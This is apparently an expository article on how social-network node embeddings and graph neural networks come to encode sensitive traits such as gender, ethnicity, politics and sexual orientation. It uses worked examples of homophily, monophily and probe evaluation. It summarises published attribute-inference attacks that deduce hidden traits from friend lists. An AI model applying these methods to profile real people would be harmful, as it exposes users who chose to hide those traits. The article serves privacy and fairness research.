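# Sensitive attributes in social-network embeddings: privacy and fairness risks

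## Social graphs, node embeddings and the two risks

A node embedding is a vector (a short list of numbers) that represents one member of a network. It is computed from the links between members, so that members who are close together in the network have similar vectors. Social platforms compute these vectors for hundreds of millions of users and use them to suggest friends, rank content and look for abusive accounts. Friends tend to resemble one another in gender, ethnicity, politics or home town (homophily), so the vectors can contain information about traits that a user never entered. This creates a risk of disclosure, in which someone with access to the vectors infers a private trait, and a risk of unequal treatment, in which a system that uses the vectors serves one group worse than another.

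Social-network embeddings are built from a social graph, which is a set of people (the nodes) and the ties between them (the links). For example, Ana, Ben and Carla are all friends with one another, and so are Dan, Eva and Femi. The only link between the two groups is the friendship between Carla and Dan. An adjacency matrix records these friendships in a table with a row and a column for each person, with a 1 where two people are friends and a 0 where they are not.

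| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Femi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up a row gives that person's degree, or number of friends, which is three for Carla and Dan and two for everyone else. On a real platform, the rows are unmanageably long. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the friendship graph of the Russian social network VK, which has 194 million users and 28 billion links. Each user's row would have 194 million entries, nearly all of them zeros. An embedding replaces that row with around 128 numbers.

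### Embeddings from random walks

One family of methods comes from language processing. A skip-gram model learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) applies this method to networks by treating each person as a word and each random walk through the network as a sentence. A walk starts at a person, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on for a fixed number of steps. "Ana, Ben, Carla, Ana, Carla, Dan" is one such walk. The program takes many walks from each person (80 in the main experiments).

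Training then goes through the walks one person at a time. It looks at everyone within a window of, say, ten steps on either side and adjusts the vectors to make those companions more probable. In the version that Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, set out, the probability of meeting person n near person u is

P(n | u) = exp( f(n) · f(u) ) / Σ exp( f(v) · f(u) ), with the sum over every person v in the network.

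Here f(u) is u's vector, and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Frequent companions become probable only if their vectors have a large dot product, so training pushes those vectors to point the same way. Computing the full sum for millions of people would take too long, so node2vec approximates it by comparing true companions with a few people drawn at random.

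In the toy network, a two-step walk from Ana ends at Dan one time in six and cannot reach Eva or Femi. Ana's vector should therefore end up close to Ben's and Carla's. Two people who aren't friends can also get similar vectors if they share most of their acquaintances.

Grover and Leskovec added two parameters, p and q, to steer the walk. Suppose the walk has just moved from Ana to Carla. It can go back to Ana (with weight 1/p), on to Ben, who is also Ana's friend (weight 1), or out to Dan, who is not (weight 1/q). When p and q are both 1, the three moves are equally likely and the method reduces to DeepWalk. With p still at 1, the walk goes out to Dan half the time if q is 0.5 and one time in five if q is 2.

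This setting affects what similarity between two vectors means. Grover and Leskovec tested it on a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, with a link between any two who appear together. At q = 0.5, the clusters of vectors matched groups of characters who share a subplot. At q = 2, they matched roles, and characters who connect subplots fell into one cluster. An embedding can therefore record which circle a person belongs to or their position in it. A trait that friends tend to share would probably show up more strongly in an embedding that records circles.

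Neither method looks at anyone's profile. Links are the only input.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network, or GNN, usually starts with facts about each person and mixes in facts about their friends in successive rounds, called layers. In the simplest version, each layer replaces a person's number with the average of that number and their friends' numbers. Suppose the number is age, and Ana is 20, Ben 22, Carla 24, Dan 50, Eva 52 and Femi 54. After one layer, Carla's value is 29, the average of her own age and those of Ana, Ben and Dan, while Ana's is 22. After two layers, Ana's value rises to about 24.3 because Carla's value, which is now averaged into hers, already includes Dan's age. Each extra layer brings in information from people one link further away.

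Working systems put learned weights into this averaging. In GraphSAGE, the method of Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, a layer first combines the friends' current vectors, for instance by taking their mean. It places the result alongside the person's own current vector, multiplies the pair by a weight matrix W, applies a simple nonlinear function σ and rescales the outcome to length one. Leaving out the rescaling, the update for person v is

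new h(v) = σ( W · [ h(v), mean of h(u) over v's friends u ] ).

Training determines W. When no labels are available, Hamilton and colleagues use a loss that is lower when people who appear together on short random walks have similar vectors and random pairs have dissimilar ones. DeepWalk has the same aim but uses a different method.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, write a whole layer as one matrix product:

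new H = σ( D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H W ).

H stacks everyone's vectors. A is the adjacency matrix with 1s added along the diagonal, so that each person counts as their own neighbour, and D holds its row sums. The two D terms divide each link by the square root of the product of the two people's row sums, so a tie to somebody with thousands of friends carries little weight. Kipf and Welling used the method to sort scientific papers by topic, given the citations between them and 20 labelled papers per topic. The same procedure predicts how someone votes when it is applied to people and political parties instead of papers and topics.

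The walk-based methods DeepWalk and node2vec learn a separate vector for each person and need more training when someone joins. A GNN instead learns a function that can compute a newcomer's vector from their features and links. A GNN can also take profile data as input, which may include the sensitive trait itself. VK's model takes gender, age and number of friends as input.

### What platforms do with the vectors

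Friend suggestion is the best documented use. *Heterogeneous Edge Embeddings for Friend Recommendation* (2019) describes how the Hike app recomputed its social graph every day and stored each user's vector in a search index. To suggest friends, the app fetched the users whose vectors were nearest to a given user's and scored them with a second model. Snapchat uses a similar method at a larger scale. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a friend-recommendation graph of about 900 million nodes and 16.8 billion links. A GNN produces new embeddings daily, and nearest-neighbour search over them has become the largest source of friend candidates. VK uses the vectors to help rank candidates that other programs have found. In a two-week experiment on live traffic, Utushkin and colleagues measured 16% more friend additions from recommendations than under the previous ranker.

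Companies reuse embeddings for tasks other than the one that produced them. Snapchat's engineers reused the friend embeddings to rank lenses, to improve search by display name and to detect bad actors, where the product's own metrics rose by more than 25%. Zhao and colleagues tested GNNs for advertising offline, including one on a graph that links users to web ads and has demographics among its user features. They also report that older DeepWalk-style vectors remain useful alongside GNNs. Such reuse increases both risks. A vector that a company computed to suggest friends can later help decide which accounts it flags as abusive, and any information the vector contains about a user's background can then affect that decision.

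### Sensitive attributes and how to score a guess

A sensitive attribute is a trait whose disclosure or use can harm a person, such as ethnicity, health, sexual orientation or political view. A proxy is other data that correlates with the attribute closely enough to stand in for it, as a first name often does for gender. Embeddings can act as proxies, but this is hard to detect by inspecting the vector because its entries don't have labels like "gender".

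To find out whether embeddings reveal a sensitive attribute, researchers train a probe, which is a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the embeddings. They fit it on people whose attribute they know and test it on others. Predicting an undisclosed attribute this way is called attribute inference, and how well it appears to work depends heavily on the score used to measure it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have a chronic illness and a probe labels all 1,000 healthy. It has found nobody, yet its accuracy is 90%. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey of the field, warns that accuracy misleads when classes are this unequal and that researchers then add precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of people given a label who deserve it, recall is the share of deserving people who get it, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

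F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 does not remove the problem. The useless probe has precision 0.90 and recall 1 for the healthy class, so its F1 is 0.95 for that class and 0 for the ill class. Averaging over the two classes (macro-F1) gives 0.47, while pooling all predictions (micro-F1) gives 0.90. A paper could report any of these as "the F1 score".

The remedy is to report the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common class, next to the result. Perozzi and colleagues did so when they used the links between 10,312 bloggers to predict each blogger's topics. With a tenth of the bloggers labelled, the majority guess had a micro-F1 of 16.5% and a macro-F1 of 2.5%. DeepWalk's vectors reached 36.0% and 21.3%, so the links held information about the bloggers' interests.

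*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) tested whether probes could predict gender, recorded in three categories, from embeddings of 4,039 Facebook accounts. The best probe reached an F1 of 0.61, but the paper gives no majority baseline, so we can't tell from this score alone whether the embeddings leaked gender. If 60% of those users shared one gender, a probe that always guessed it would have a micro-F1 of 0.60, and the embeddings would have revealed almost nothing.

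AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A constant guess gives an AUC of 0.5 however common the trait is, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can also be used for friend suggestions, with accepted suggestions in place of people who have the trait. At VK, ranking candidates by popularity gave an AUC of 0.505. The GNN reached 0.524 when gender, age and number of friends were its only inputs, 0.600 when it had trainable user-ID vectors and no profile data, and 0.628 with both. Position in the graph was much more useful than the profile for predicting friendships. The system with the AUC of 0.628 raised friend additions by 16%, so a score that looks low can still matter a good deal at the scale of a platform.

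### Disclosure and unequal treatment

Disclosure can happen without anyone being treated differently. Suppose a music service publishes its users' embeddings for research, with names and profiles removed. Some users state their country publicly and others hide it. An outsider who can match vectors to accounts could train a probe on the users who state their country, then use it to infer the country of the rest. Duddu and colleagues tested the inference step of such an attack on 7,624 LastFM users, and their best probe reached an F1 of 0.83 over 18 locations. This result is harder to explain by a majority guess than the gender result, though they again report no baseline. In such an attack, a woman who hid her country because she had fled it would lose control of that fact even though her recommendations stayed the same, and she might never find out.

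Unequal treatment can happen without anyone looking up the sensitive attribute. *CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad et al., 2021) discusses news of job openings or loans that spreads through a social network from a few starting users. One published method picks those users by clustering the embeddings and starting from the centre of each cluster. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up a tenth of the network and has few links to everyone else. If the method produces only a few large clusters, every centre may fall within the majority, and most of the minority may never hear about the jobs, even though the program has no ethnicity data and no employee has tried to infer anyone's ethnicity. *CrossWalk* measures the harm by how much the share of people reached varies between groups.

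The two risks require different evidence. A probe that beats its baseline shows that the vectors encode the attribute, but not whether any system that uses them treats people worse. Deleting the gender column from a database does not help the people who never received the job news, because the program never used that column. Finding them means comparing outcomes between groups, which requires knowing or guessing who belongs to which group.

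## How links reveal attributes: homophily and monophily

Guessing a hidden trait doesn't require an embedding. A list of friends can be enough if the trait is public for some of them. How well the guess works depends largely on how closely friendship follows the trait. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, measure this with the homophily index, which for a group r is

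h(r) = (links from members of r to other members of r) / (all links of members of r).

A friendship inside the group counts twice, once for each friend. In the toy network from the previous section, suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla speak Spanish at home. Their links total seven, and six go to other Spanish speakers, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. The index can be different for another trait in the same network. If Ana, Carla and Eva play chess, their links also total seven, but only two go to other chess players, so the index is 2/7, or 0.29.

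The index is hard to interpret without knowing the group's share of the population. Altenburger and Ugander used Facebook friendships from 100 US colleges in 2005 and excluded three women's colleges where more than 98% of the users were women. At such a college, a woman who picked her friends at random would have an index of about 0.98, even with no homophily. For a group that makes up 3% of a network, an index of 0.30 would be ten times the value expected by chance.

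Members of a group can have mostly in-group friends because they prefer one another (choice homophily) or because they rarely meet anyone else (induced homophily). For example, a man who studies engineering may have mostly male friends because most of his classmates are men. Preference and opportunity also interact. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026) found that students in school classes named fewer friends when a larger share of their classmates were of the other gender. In the fitted lines, a rise in that share from 40% to 60% corresponds to about 0.6 fewer friends for a boy and 0.4 fewer for a girl. Students with fewer same-gender classmates may not fully make up the difference with friends of the other gender. The homophily index reflects both choice and opportunity, and an attacker can exploit homophily regardless of its cause.

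Homophily is much stronger for some traits than for others. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compares earlier measurements using the ratio of observed to expected ties between groups. A ratio of 1 means that ties between groups are as common as expected by chance, and a lower ratio means stronger homophily.

| Network | Gender | Age | Race or ethnicity | Religion |
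|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace friends | 1.04 | – | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Tuenti friends | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Americans' confidants, 1985 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Americans' confidants, 2004 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Race and religion divide these networks sharply, while gender hardly affects online friendship. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024) has similar figures for gender in larger networks. Its values on the Coleman index, where 0 means chance mixing, range from −0.2 to 0.2 for phone calls among 2.2 million people and for friendships on three online networks. A network-wide average can hide pockets of strong homophily, for example among first-year students.

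### From a friend list to a guess

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, A and B, and 80% of everyone's links stay within their own group. A user who hides their group has seven friends in A and three in B. If the user belongs to A, the probability of such a list is proportional to 0.8^7 × 0.2^3. If the user belongs to B, it is proportional to 0.2^7 × 0.8^3. Dividing one by the other gives

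4^7 / 4^3 = 4^4 = 256.

The groups are equally large, so the odds are 256 to 1 that the user belongs to A, a probability of 99.6%.

These odds are far too high. The formula uses only the difference between the two counts, so a user with 52 friends in A and 48 in B also gets odds of 256 to 1, even though such an even split seems like weak evidence.

Friends often arrive together, through a family, a class or a team, so it is a mistake to treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. If the seven friends in A all came from one football team, they might provide little more evidence than one friend. Counting them as one reverses the odds, to 16 to 1 in favour of B. People also differ in their taste in friends, and some members of B like the company of people in A. For both reasons, a long friend list contains less information than its length suggests.

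### Early attacks on hidden profiles

Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, ran some of the first tests of such guesses on real profiles. Using data from several sites, they hid an attribute for a random half of the users and tried to recover it from the other half. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, they predicted country in a sample of 9,179 users from 55 countries. On Facebook, they predicted gender among the 1,598 first-year students of a small college, and political views, in six categories, among the 965 who stated them.

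The simplest attack on links gave each user the most common value among their friends. Another, called LINK, trained a classifier on users' whole rows of the adjacency matrix to learn which attribute the friends of particular people tend to have. A third attack used group memberships instead of friendships. The Facebook data had no groups, so favourite books, music and films took their place. The table gives the percentage of hidden users that each attack classified correctly.

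| Attack | Flickr country | Facebook gender | Facebook politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 27.7 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Most common value among friends | 28.4 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| LINK | 56.5 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| Groups or favourites | 63.5 | 73.4 | 45.2 |
| LINK and groups together | 64.8 | 72.5 | 57.8 |

Predicting a user's attributes from the most common values among their friends barely beat the baseline for any attribute. Group memberships were much more useful for predicting country, especially when Zheleva and Getoor kept only groups whose members came mostly from one place. The attack then made predictions for only about half of the hidden users, but 83.6% of those predictions were correct. Some of the useful groups had names that didn't suggest a country. One of these, "::PONX::", was named after a Mexican magazine and helped predict the country of a user who claimed to be from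 all over the world.

Every attack failed to infer political views, probably because friendship at this college hardly followed politics. Of the friendships, 40.3% joined students with the same political label, when random mixing of those labels would give about 38%. Friendship did not follow gender either, since 49.9% of friendships joined people of the same gender. LINK still predicted gender correctly 68.6% of the time, which homophily cannot explain.

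Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied a more sensitive trait, sexual orientation, in a class project named *Gaydar*, published in 2009. They analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and predicted a man's orientation from the percentage of his friends who identified themselves as gay men. According to FlowingData's summary, gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men. The classifier labelled 17% of the gay men in the test data as straight and 22% of the straight men as gay.

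Although those error rates look moderate, most of the men flagged as gay would be straight, because gay men are a small minority. According to Madisonian's *Using data from the social network Facebook, MIT students find* (2009), the training sample had 1,544 straight, 21 bisexual and 33 gay men. Leaving out the bisexual men, a classifier with these error rates would correctly flag about 27 gay men in such a group and wrongly flag about 340 straight ones. Only about 7% of the flagged men would be gay, compared with 2% of the whole group. Friend lists did contain information about orientation, but a flag was weak evidence about any one man, though it could still harm him whether or not it was correct.

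Marcus (2009), in *'Too much information'*, reports that the students also tried the program on men whom they privately knew to be gay, and it identified all of them. That check did not measure how often the program wrongly labelled other men as gay. The method worked less well for lesbians and bisexual people, so the result holds only for gay men. Its labels came from men who stated their orientation on Facebook, and men who conceal it may have fewer openly gay friends and be harder to detect.

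### Political orientation from follow links

Political views looked safe at Zheleva and Getoor's college, but friendship among first-year students is only one kind of link. Twitter users chose which politicians to follow, and Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, used those choices to place 301,537 Americans on a scale from left to right. His model gives every user and every political account a position on the scale and sets

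P(user i follows account j) = logistic( popularity of j + political interest of i − γ × (position of i − position of j)² ).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how quickly the probability of following falls with distance. A user is therefore unlikely to follow a politician with distant views unless that politician is very popular or the user follows many political accounts. The model requires no opinion survey, so Barberá supplied only the follower lists of 318 political accounts and starting values by party to set which end of the scale is the left. Fitting the model places accounts with the same followers close together and users near the accounts they follow.

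To check the positions, Barberá matched 2,707 users with records of campaign donations. Of those to the right of the median, 90% had given to Republican candidates, and of those to the left, 98% had given to Democrats. Overall, the side of the median a user fell on matched the party they gave to about 95% of the time, compared with about 64% for always guessing "Democrat". In Ohio, where party registration is public, most registered Republicans had positions to the right of most registered Democrats.

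Donors are an easy test, however, because they have unusually clear loyalties. Barberá's users also had to follow at least three political accounts and to have tweeted repeatedly about Barack Obama or Mitt Romney before the 2012 election. Accuracy would probably be lower for people with little interest in politics. The model assumes that a user's follow decisions are independent once position, popularity and interest are fixed, so its estimates can be overconfident in the same way as the calculation with ten friends.

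The approach is still in use. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) fitted a simpler version to 50,000 Twitter users, then labelled the online friends of a panel of voters as Democrats, Republicans or neither. Users needed to follow only three of the chosen political accounts to receive a score. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) cites similar results for the political pages that Americans connected with on Facebook. How much a link reveals about politics therefore depends heavily on what people use the link for.

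### Gender and monophily

Gender should be hard to infer from links. Altenburger and Ugander examined the Amherst College network, which was half women and half men. The homophily index was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men. This gender homophily was statistically significant but almost useless for prediction. Even if the index were 0.55 for both, and even with the overconfident formula, the odds that a user with seven friends of one gender and three of the other shares the majority's gender would be only (0.55/0.45)^4, or 2.2 to 1.

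They found a different pattern that does help, and named it monophily, from the Greek for "love of one". Homophily is the average preference in a group, and monophily is how much individuals vary around that average. Suppose half of the women and half of the men in a network have 80% female friends, and everyone else has 20%. On average, each gender's links split evenly between women and men, so there is no homophily. Yet each person's friends are mostly of one gender, which may or may not be their own.

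To measure this, Altenburger and Ugander give each person i a preference h(i), the probability that any one of i's friends belongs to i's own group. Within a group, these preferences have mean h and variance φ × h × (1 − h). The overdispersion parameter φ is zero when everyone has the same preference and grows as people differ more. In the published version of the work, *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (2018), they derive what this does to a person with d friends:

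variance of the number of in-group friends = d × h × (1 − h) × (1 + (d − 1) × φ).

The last factor is the extra variation. At Amherst, φ was 0.04 for both genders. Even this small value makes the factor almost 4 for a student with about 75 friends, the average at the colleges in the study. In a network split evenly by gender, chance alone would give that student's number of same-gender friends a standard deviation of 4.3, and a φ of 0.04 raises it to 8.6.

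The same parameter corrects the odds of 256 to 1. If preferences still average 80% but vary between people according to a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, seven friends in A and three in B give odds of about 43 to 1 when φ is 0.04. The odds are about 5 to 1 when φ is 0.2, roughly the value Altenburger and Ugander found for links between political blogs. For the user with 52 friends in A and 48 in B, the odds fall to 2.6 to 1 even when φ is 0.04.

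Altenburger and Ugander found the same pattern as at Amherst in all 97 coeducational colleges in the data. At every college, the observed variation among both women and men was larger than chance could plausibly produce if preferences were identical (p < 0.001), while the homophily indices stayed close to each gender's share of the students.

### Why friends of friends reveal more

Monophily makes people resemble their friends' friends without making them resemble their friends. In the example with 80% and 20% preferences, suppose Maya hides her gender and is friends with Tom. If 80% of Tom's friends are women, then Maya is a woman with probability 0.8. Tom's gender doesn't help predict hers, because men are as likely to prefer female friends as male ones. Two friends of the same person share a gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while two people who are friends with each other share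 one only half the time.

A one-hop method uses the attributes of a person's friends, and a two-hop method uses those of their friends' friends. The attack that copied the majority of friends was a one-hop method. LINK looks like one too, because its input is a list of friends, but Altenburger and Ugander showed that its power comes from two hops away. They worked this out for a version that uses naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every input as independent. With equal numbers of women and men among the labelled users, the odds that a user is a woman are approximately

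the product, over the user's friends, of (w + 1) / (m + 1),

where w and m are the numbers of women and men among that friend's labelled friends. A friend with 30 labelled female friends and 10 labelled male ones multiplies the odds by 31/11, or 2.8. The friend's own gender does not appear in the formula. These odds are overconfident too, but an attacker who only wants to rank users from most to least likely doesn't need accurate odds.

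This explains Zheleva and Getoor's gender result. LINK could learn which students had mostly female or mostly male friends, whatever their own gender. Predicting a student's gender from the majority gender of their friends relies on homophily, which was absent.

Altenburger and Ugander then tested whether monophily alone is enough to predict attributes, using artificial networks in which they could control it. They started from the stochastic block model, which puts people in groups and links each pair with a probability that depends only on their groups. Their overdispersed version gives each person individual rates for in-group and out-group links, both drawn from beta distributions, and links pairs according to those rates. With homophily only, one-hop and two-hop methods all worked. With monophily only, the one-hop methods did no better than chance, while LINK and a majority vote among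 friends of friends predicted well.

The college networks fit this account. When half of the students had labels, a vote among friends of friends predicted gender with a considerably higher AUC than a vote among friends. The vote among friends did better at colleges with more homophily, and the vote among friends of friends did better at colleges with more monophily. MIT was a partial exception, because the vote among friends of friends had a higher AUC there but was less accurate than the vote among friends when the cut-off between "woman" and "man" was based on each gender's share of the students.

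Results from high schools were more mixed. In the Add Health survey, US students could name at most five male and five female friends, which limited how far a student's own list could lean toward one gender. At one school that Altenburger and Ugander examined in detail, a vote among friends predicted gender better than a vote among friends of friends when the direction of nominations was ignored. But the cap on friend lists was not enough to protect the attribute, because the survey did not limit how many students could name the same person, and LINK could still predict gender from the direction of the nominations. If only girls name a certain student, for example, naming that student reveals that one is a girl.

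All of these tests on Facebook and high-school data hid labels at random. Altenburger and Ugander first removed the users who had not stated a gender, about 8% at the average college. People who choose to hide a trait may have different friends from people who state it, so predictions could be less or more accurate for them. Their study also treated gender as binary.

Despite that uncertainty, weak homophily does not show that an attribute is safe. In Zheleva and Getoor's college data, 49.9% of friendships were between students of the same gender, almost exactly what chance would produce. Anyone using that figure as a privacy check would have judged gender safe to release, but LINK would then have identified the gender of more than two in three of the students who hid it.

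## How embedding algorithms encode an attribute they were never given

LINK could predict gender from a user's whole row of friendships. An embedding compresses that row. It usually keeps information about traits that friends share, because those traits help predict which users appear near each other, though the compression could in principle discard what the friendships reveal.

### What it means to encode an attribute

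Embeddings encode an attribute if a person's vector reduces the uncertainty about that person's attribute. The size of the reduction is called mutual information. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), a paper on language models, defines it for a representation R and an attribute A as

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R).

H(A) is the entropy of the attribute, or its uncertainty in bits, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty left once the vector is known. For two groups of equal size, H(A) is 1 bit. If a guess based on the vector is right for 80% of each group, at most 0.72 bits remain, so the mutual information between vector and group is at least 0.28 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the vector and attribute are independent, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an unbiased embedding by this independence in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*.

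Mutual information is hard to compute directly for long vectors, so researchers estimate it with a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) recommends using the best-performing probe, even if it is complex. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) uses linear probes, which separate groups with a flat boundary, because their results are easier to interpret. An attacker would use whichever probe worked best, so a privacy test should include strong probes.

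In practice, embeddings count as encoding an attribute if a probe beats the majority baseline on people outside its training data. Failing to beat the baseline is less conclusive, because a stronger probe might succeed. Accuracy can also miss a leak about a rare trait. If the most revealing vectors raise the probability that a user has an illness from 3% to 30%, "healthy" is still the best guess for everyone, and only a score such as the AUC would show the leak.

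A model may not use an attribute encoded in the embeddings it works with. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a language model can use a property only if a probe could extract it, but that it may not use every property a probe can extract. Conversely, Wang and colleagues warn that fair predictions in one task do not show that the embeddings lack the attribute, since another task may use the same vectors differently.

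### Why random walks separate groups

Suppose a network has two equal groups whose members have the same average number of friends, and a share h of everyone's links stays within their group. Each step of a random walk then stays in the current group with probability h. If s(t) is the probability that the walk is in its starting group after t steps,

s(t+1) = h × s(t) + (1 − h) × (1 − s(t)).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives s(t+1) − 1/2 = (2h − 1) × (s(t) − 1/2). The walk starts in its own group, so s(0) = 1 and

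s(t) = (1 + (2h − 1)^t) / 2.

For h = 0.8, the probabilities for the first five steps are 0.80, 0.68, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.54. With a five-step window, about 64% of training pairs come from the same group, compared with 50% by chance. A ten-step window lowers this to 57%. The derivation assumes that everyone in a group is equally likely to have friends outside it.

A small excess of same-group pairs is enough to shape the vectors. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, proved that DeepWalk approximately factorises a matrix, which means that it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the matrix's entries. The entry for persons i and j is

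M(i, j) = log( frequency of i and j together / frequency expected by chance ) − log b,

where b is the number of random people that training compares with each true companion. The result holds for very long walks on a connected network, given enough dimensions.

In the example, same-group pairs occur 1.28 times as often as chance predicts and mixed pairs 0.72 times as often. The logarithms are 0.24 and −0.32. If b is 1 and every pair has exactly the value for its type, the matrix is

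M(i, j) = −0.04 + 0.28 × g(i) × g(j),

where g is +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of the other. A dot product adds up such products, one for each coordinate. The vectors can therefore reproduce the second term with a single coordinate that is +0.53 for one group and −0.53 for the other. Training has no group labels, but this coordinate is the most economical way to reproduce who appears with whom. A larger b shifts all entries equally and leaves the coordinate intact. The direction may be spread across many of the 128 numbers, but a linear probe can still find it.

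Real pairs differ from these averages, so many directions compete for space in the vectors. Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, showed that for long windows the directions are approximately eigenvectors of the network. An eigenvector here gives each person a number such that the average of their friends' numbers is a fixed multiple, the eigenvalue, of their own. In the toy network of six friends, the strongest useful eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0.80 and these values:

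| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −1 | −1 |

Ana, Ben and Carla speak Spanish at home, so the sign of this one coordinate reveals each person's language. Carla and Dan are closer to zero because they are friends with each other. Ana, Carla and Eva play chess, but their values are 1, 0.59 and −1, so the coordinate does not separate chess players from the others.

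In a large network with two equal groups, the eigenvalue for the group direction is 2h − 1. Kojaku and colleagues' result implies that node2vec can detect the groups if

(2h − 1)² × k > 1,

where k is the average number of friends. No method that uses only the links can detect them below this limit. At h = 0.8, three friends per person are enough. With 75 friends, h only has to exceed 0.56. The proof assumes that people have many friends, but in simulated networks of 100,000 people, node2vec came close to the theoretically best method even when they averaged five. *Community Detection Guarantees Using Embeddings Learned by Node2Vec* (2023) gives related guarantees for DeepWalk that allow some variation in people's number of friends.

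Kojaku and colleagues also embedded a real network of 1,222 US political blogs, whose links follow political lines, and grouped the vectors into clusters. The node2vec and DeepWalk clusters matched the blogs' liberal and conservative labels at least as well as the clusters from any other method they tested.

Traits on which linked people tend to differ are harder for random walks to pick up. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepWalk replaces each eigenvalue x with the average of x, x², x³ and so on, up to the window length. With a window of five, 0.6 becomes 0.28 but −0.6 becomes only −0.08, because its negative odd powers and positive even powers partly cancel. On a dating site where 80% of links join a woman and a man, gender would have an eigenvalue of −0.6, so DeepWalk would encode it much more weakly than a trait with h = 0.8.

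### Why averaging over friends reveals the group

Graph neural networks can encode which group a user belongs to by combining weak clues from many friends. Suppose the clue is the number of hours a user spends on video games, rescaled to average +0.2 in group A and −0.2 in group B, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Guessing the group from the sign of one user's value is right with probability Φ(0.2), or 58%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

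Now let one layer replace each user's value with the mean over 25 friends, with h = 0.8. A member of A has on average 20 friends in A and five in B, so the expected value shrinks to

(20 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.2) / 25 = 0.12.

The noise shrinks more. Averaging 25 independent values divides its standard deviation by five, to 0.2. Chance differences in how many friends belong to each group raise it slightly, to 0.203. The accuracy becomes Φ(0.12/0.203), or about 72%, and the correlation between the feature and the group rises from 0.20 to 0.51.

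Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, derived the general rule. If two people are friends with probability p when they are in the same group and q when they are not, averaging multiplies the distance between the group means by (p − q)/(p + q) and divides the variance of the noise by roughly the number of friends. For two equal groups, (p − q)/(p + q) equals 2h − 1, the same factor as in the random walk. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) shows that averaging improves a linear classifier's guess about a person with more than (p + q)²/(p − q)² friends. This threshold is 2.8 friends at h = 0.8 and 100 at h = 0.55, the same as for node2vec.

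The calculation assumes that the noise in one friend's value is independent of the noise in another's, that links depend only on the groups, and that each friend's group is a separate random draw. Real friendships violate all three assumptions. Teammates may play the same games, and people may become friends because they play together. If the noise in any two friends' values has a correlation of just 0.1, the accuracy falls from 72% to about 63%. But a real profile contains many features, and under the original assumptions, four independent clues of the same strength would raise the accuracy to about 87%.

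Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *FairSIN*. They measure leakage as the conditional entropy H(A | R) and prove that, under homophily, adding the average of their neighbours' features to a person's own widens the expected gap between a linear predictor's scores for the correct and incorrect groups. This theorem is weaker evidence than the calculation with noise, because doubling every feature would widen the gap too, but add no information.

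### Hard cases

Neither derivation produces a gender signal when h is 0.5, but such networks can still reveal gender through monophily, the variation in people's preferences for female or male friends. In the earlier example, where half of each gender has 80% female friends and everyone else has 20%, friends of friends share a gender 68% of the time. If each friendship depends on both people's preferences, the rate falls to 56% for pairs four steps apart on a walk and is only 50% for pairs an odd number of steps apart, so the average over a window of five steps is 55%.

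The strongest direction in this network puts women who prefer female friends at one end, men who prefer male friends at the other and everyone else in the middle. A probe using only this direction could identify the gender of the half of users at the two ends and would have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. A second direction separates the people in the middle, but it has a negative eigenvalue, and DeepWalk weakens it. In a graph neural network, the first layer of averaging over friends reveals a user's preference, and the second adds information about the user's own gender.

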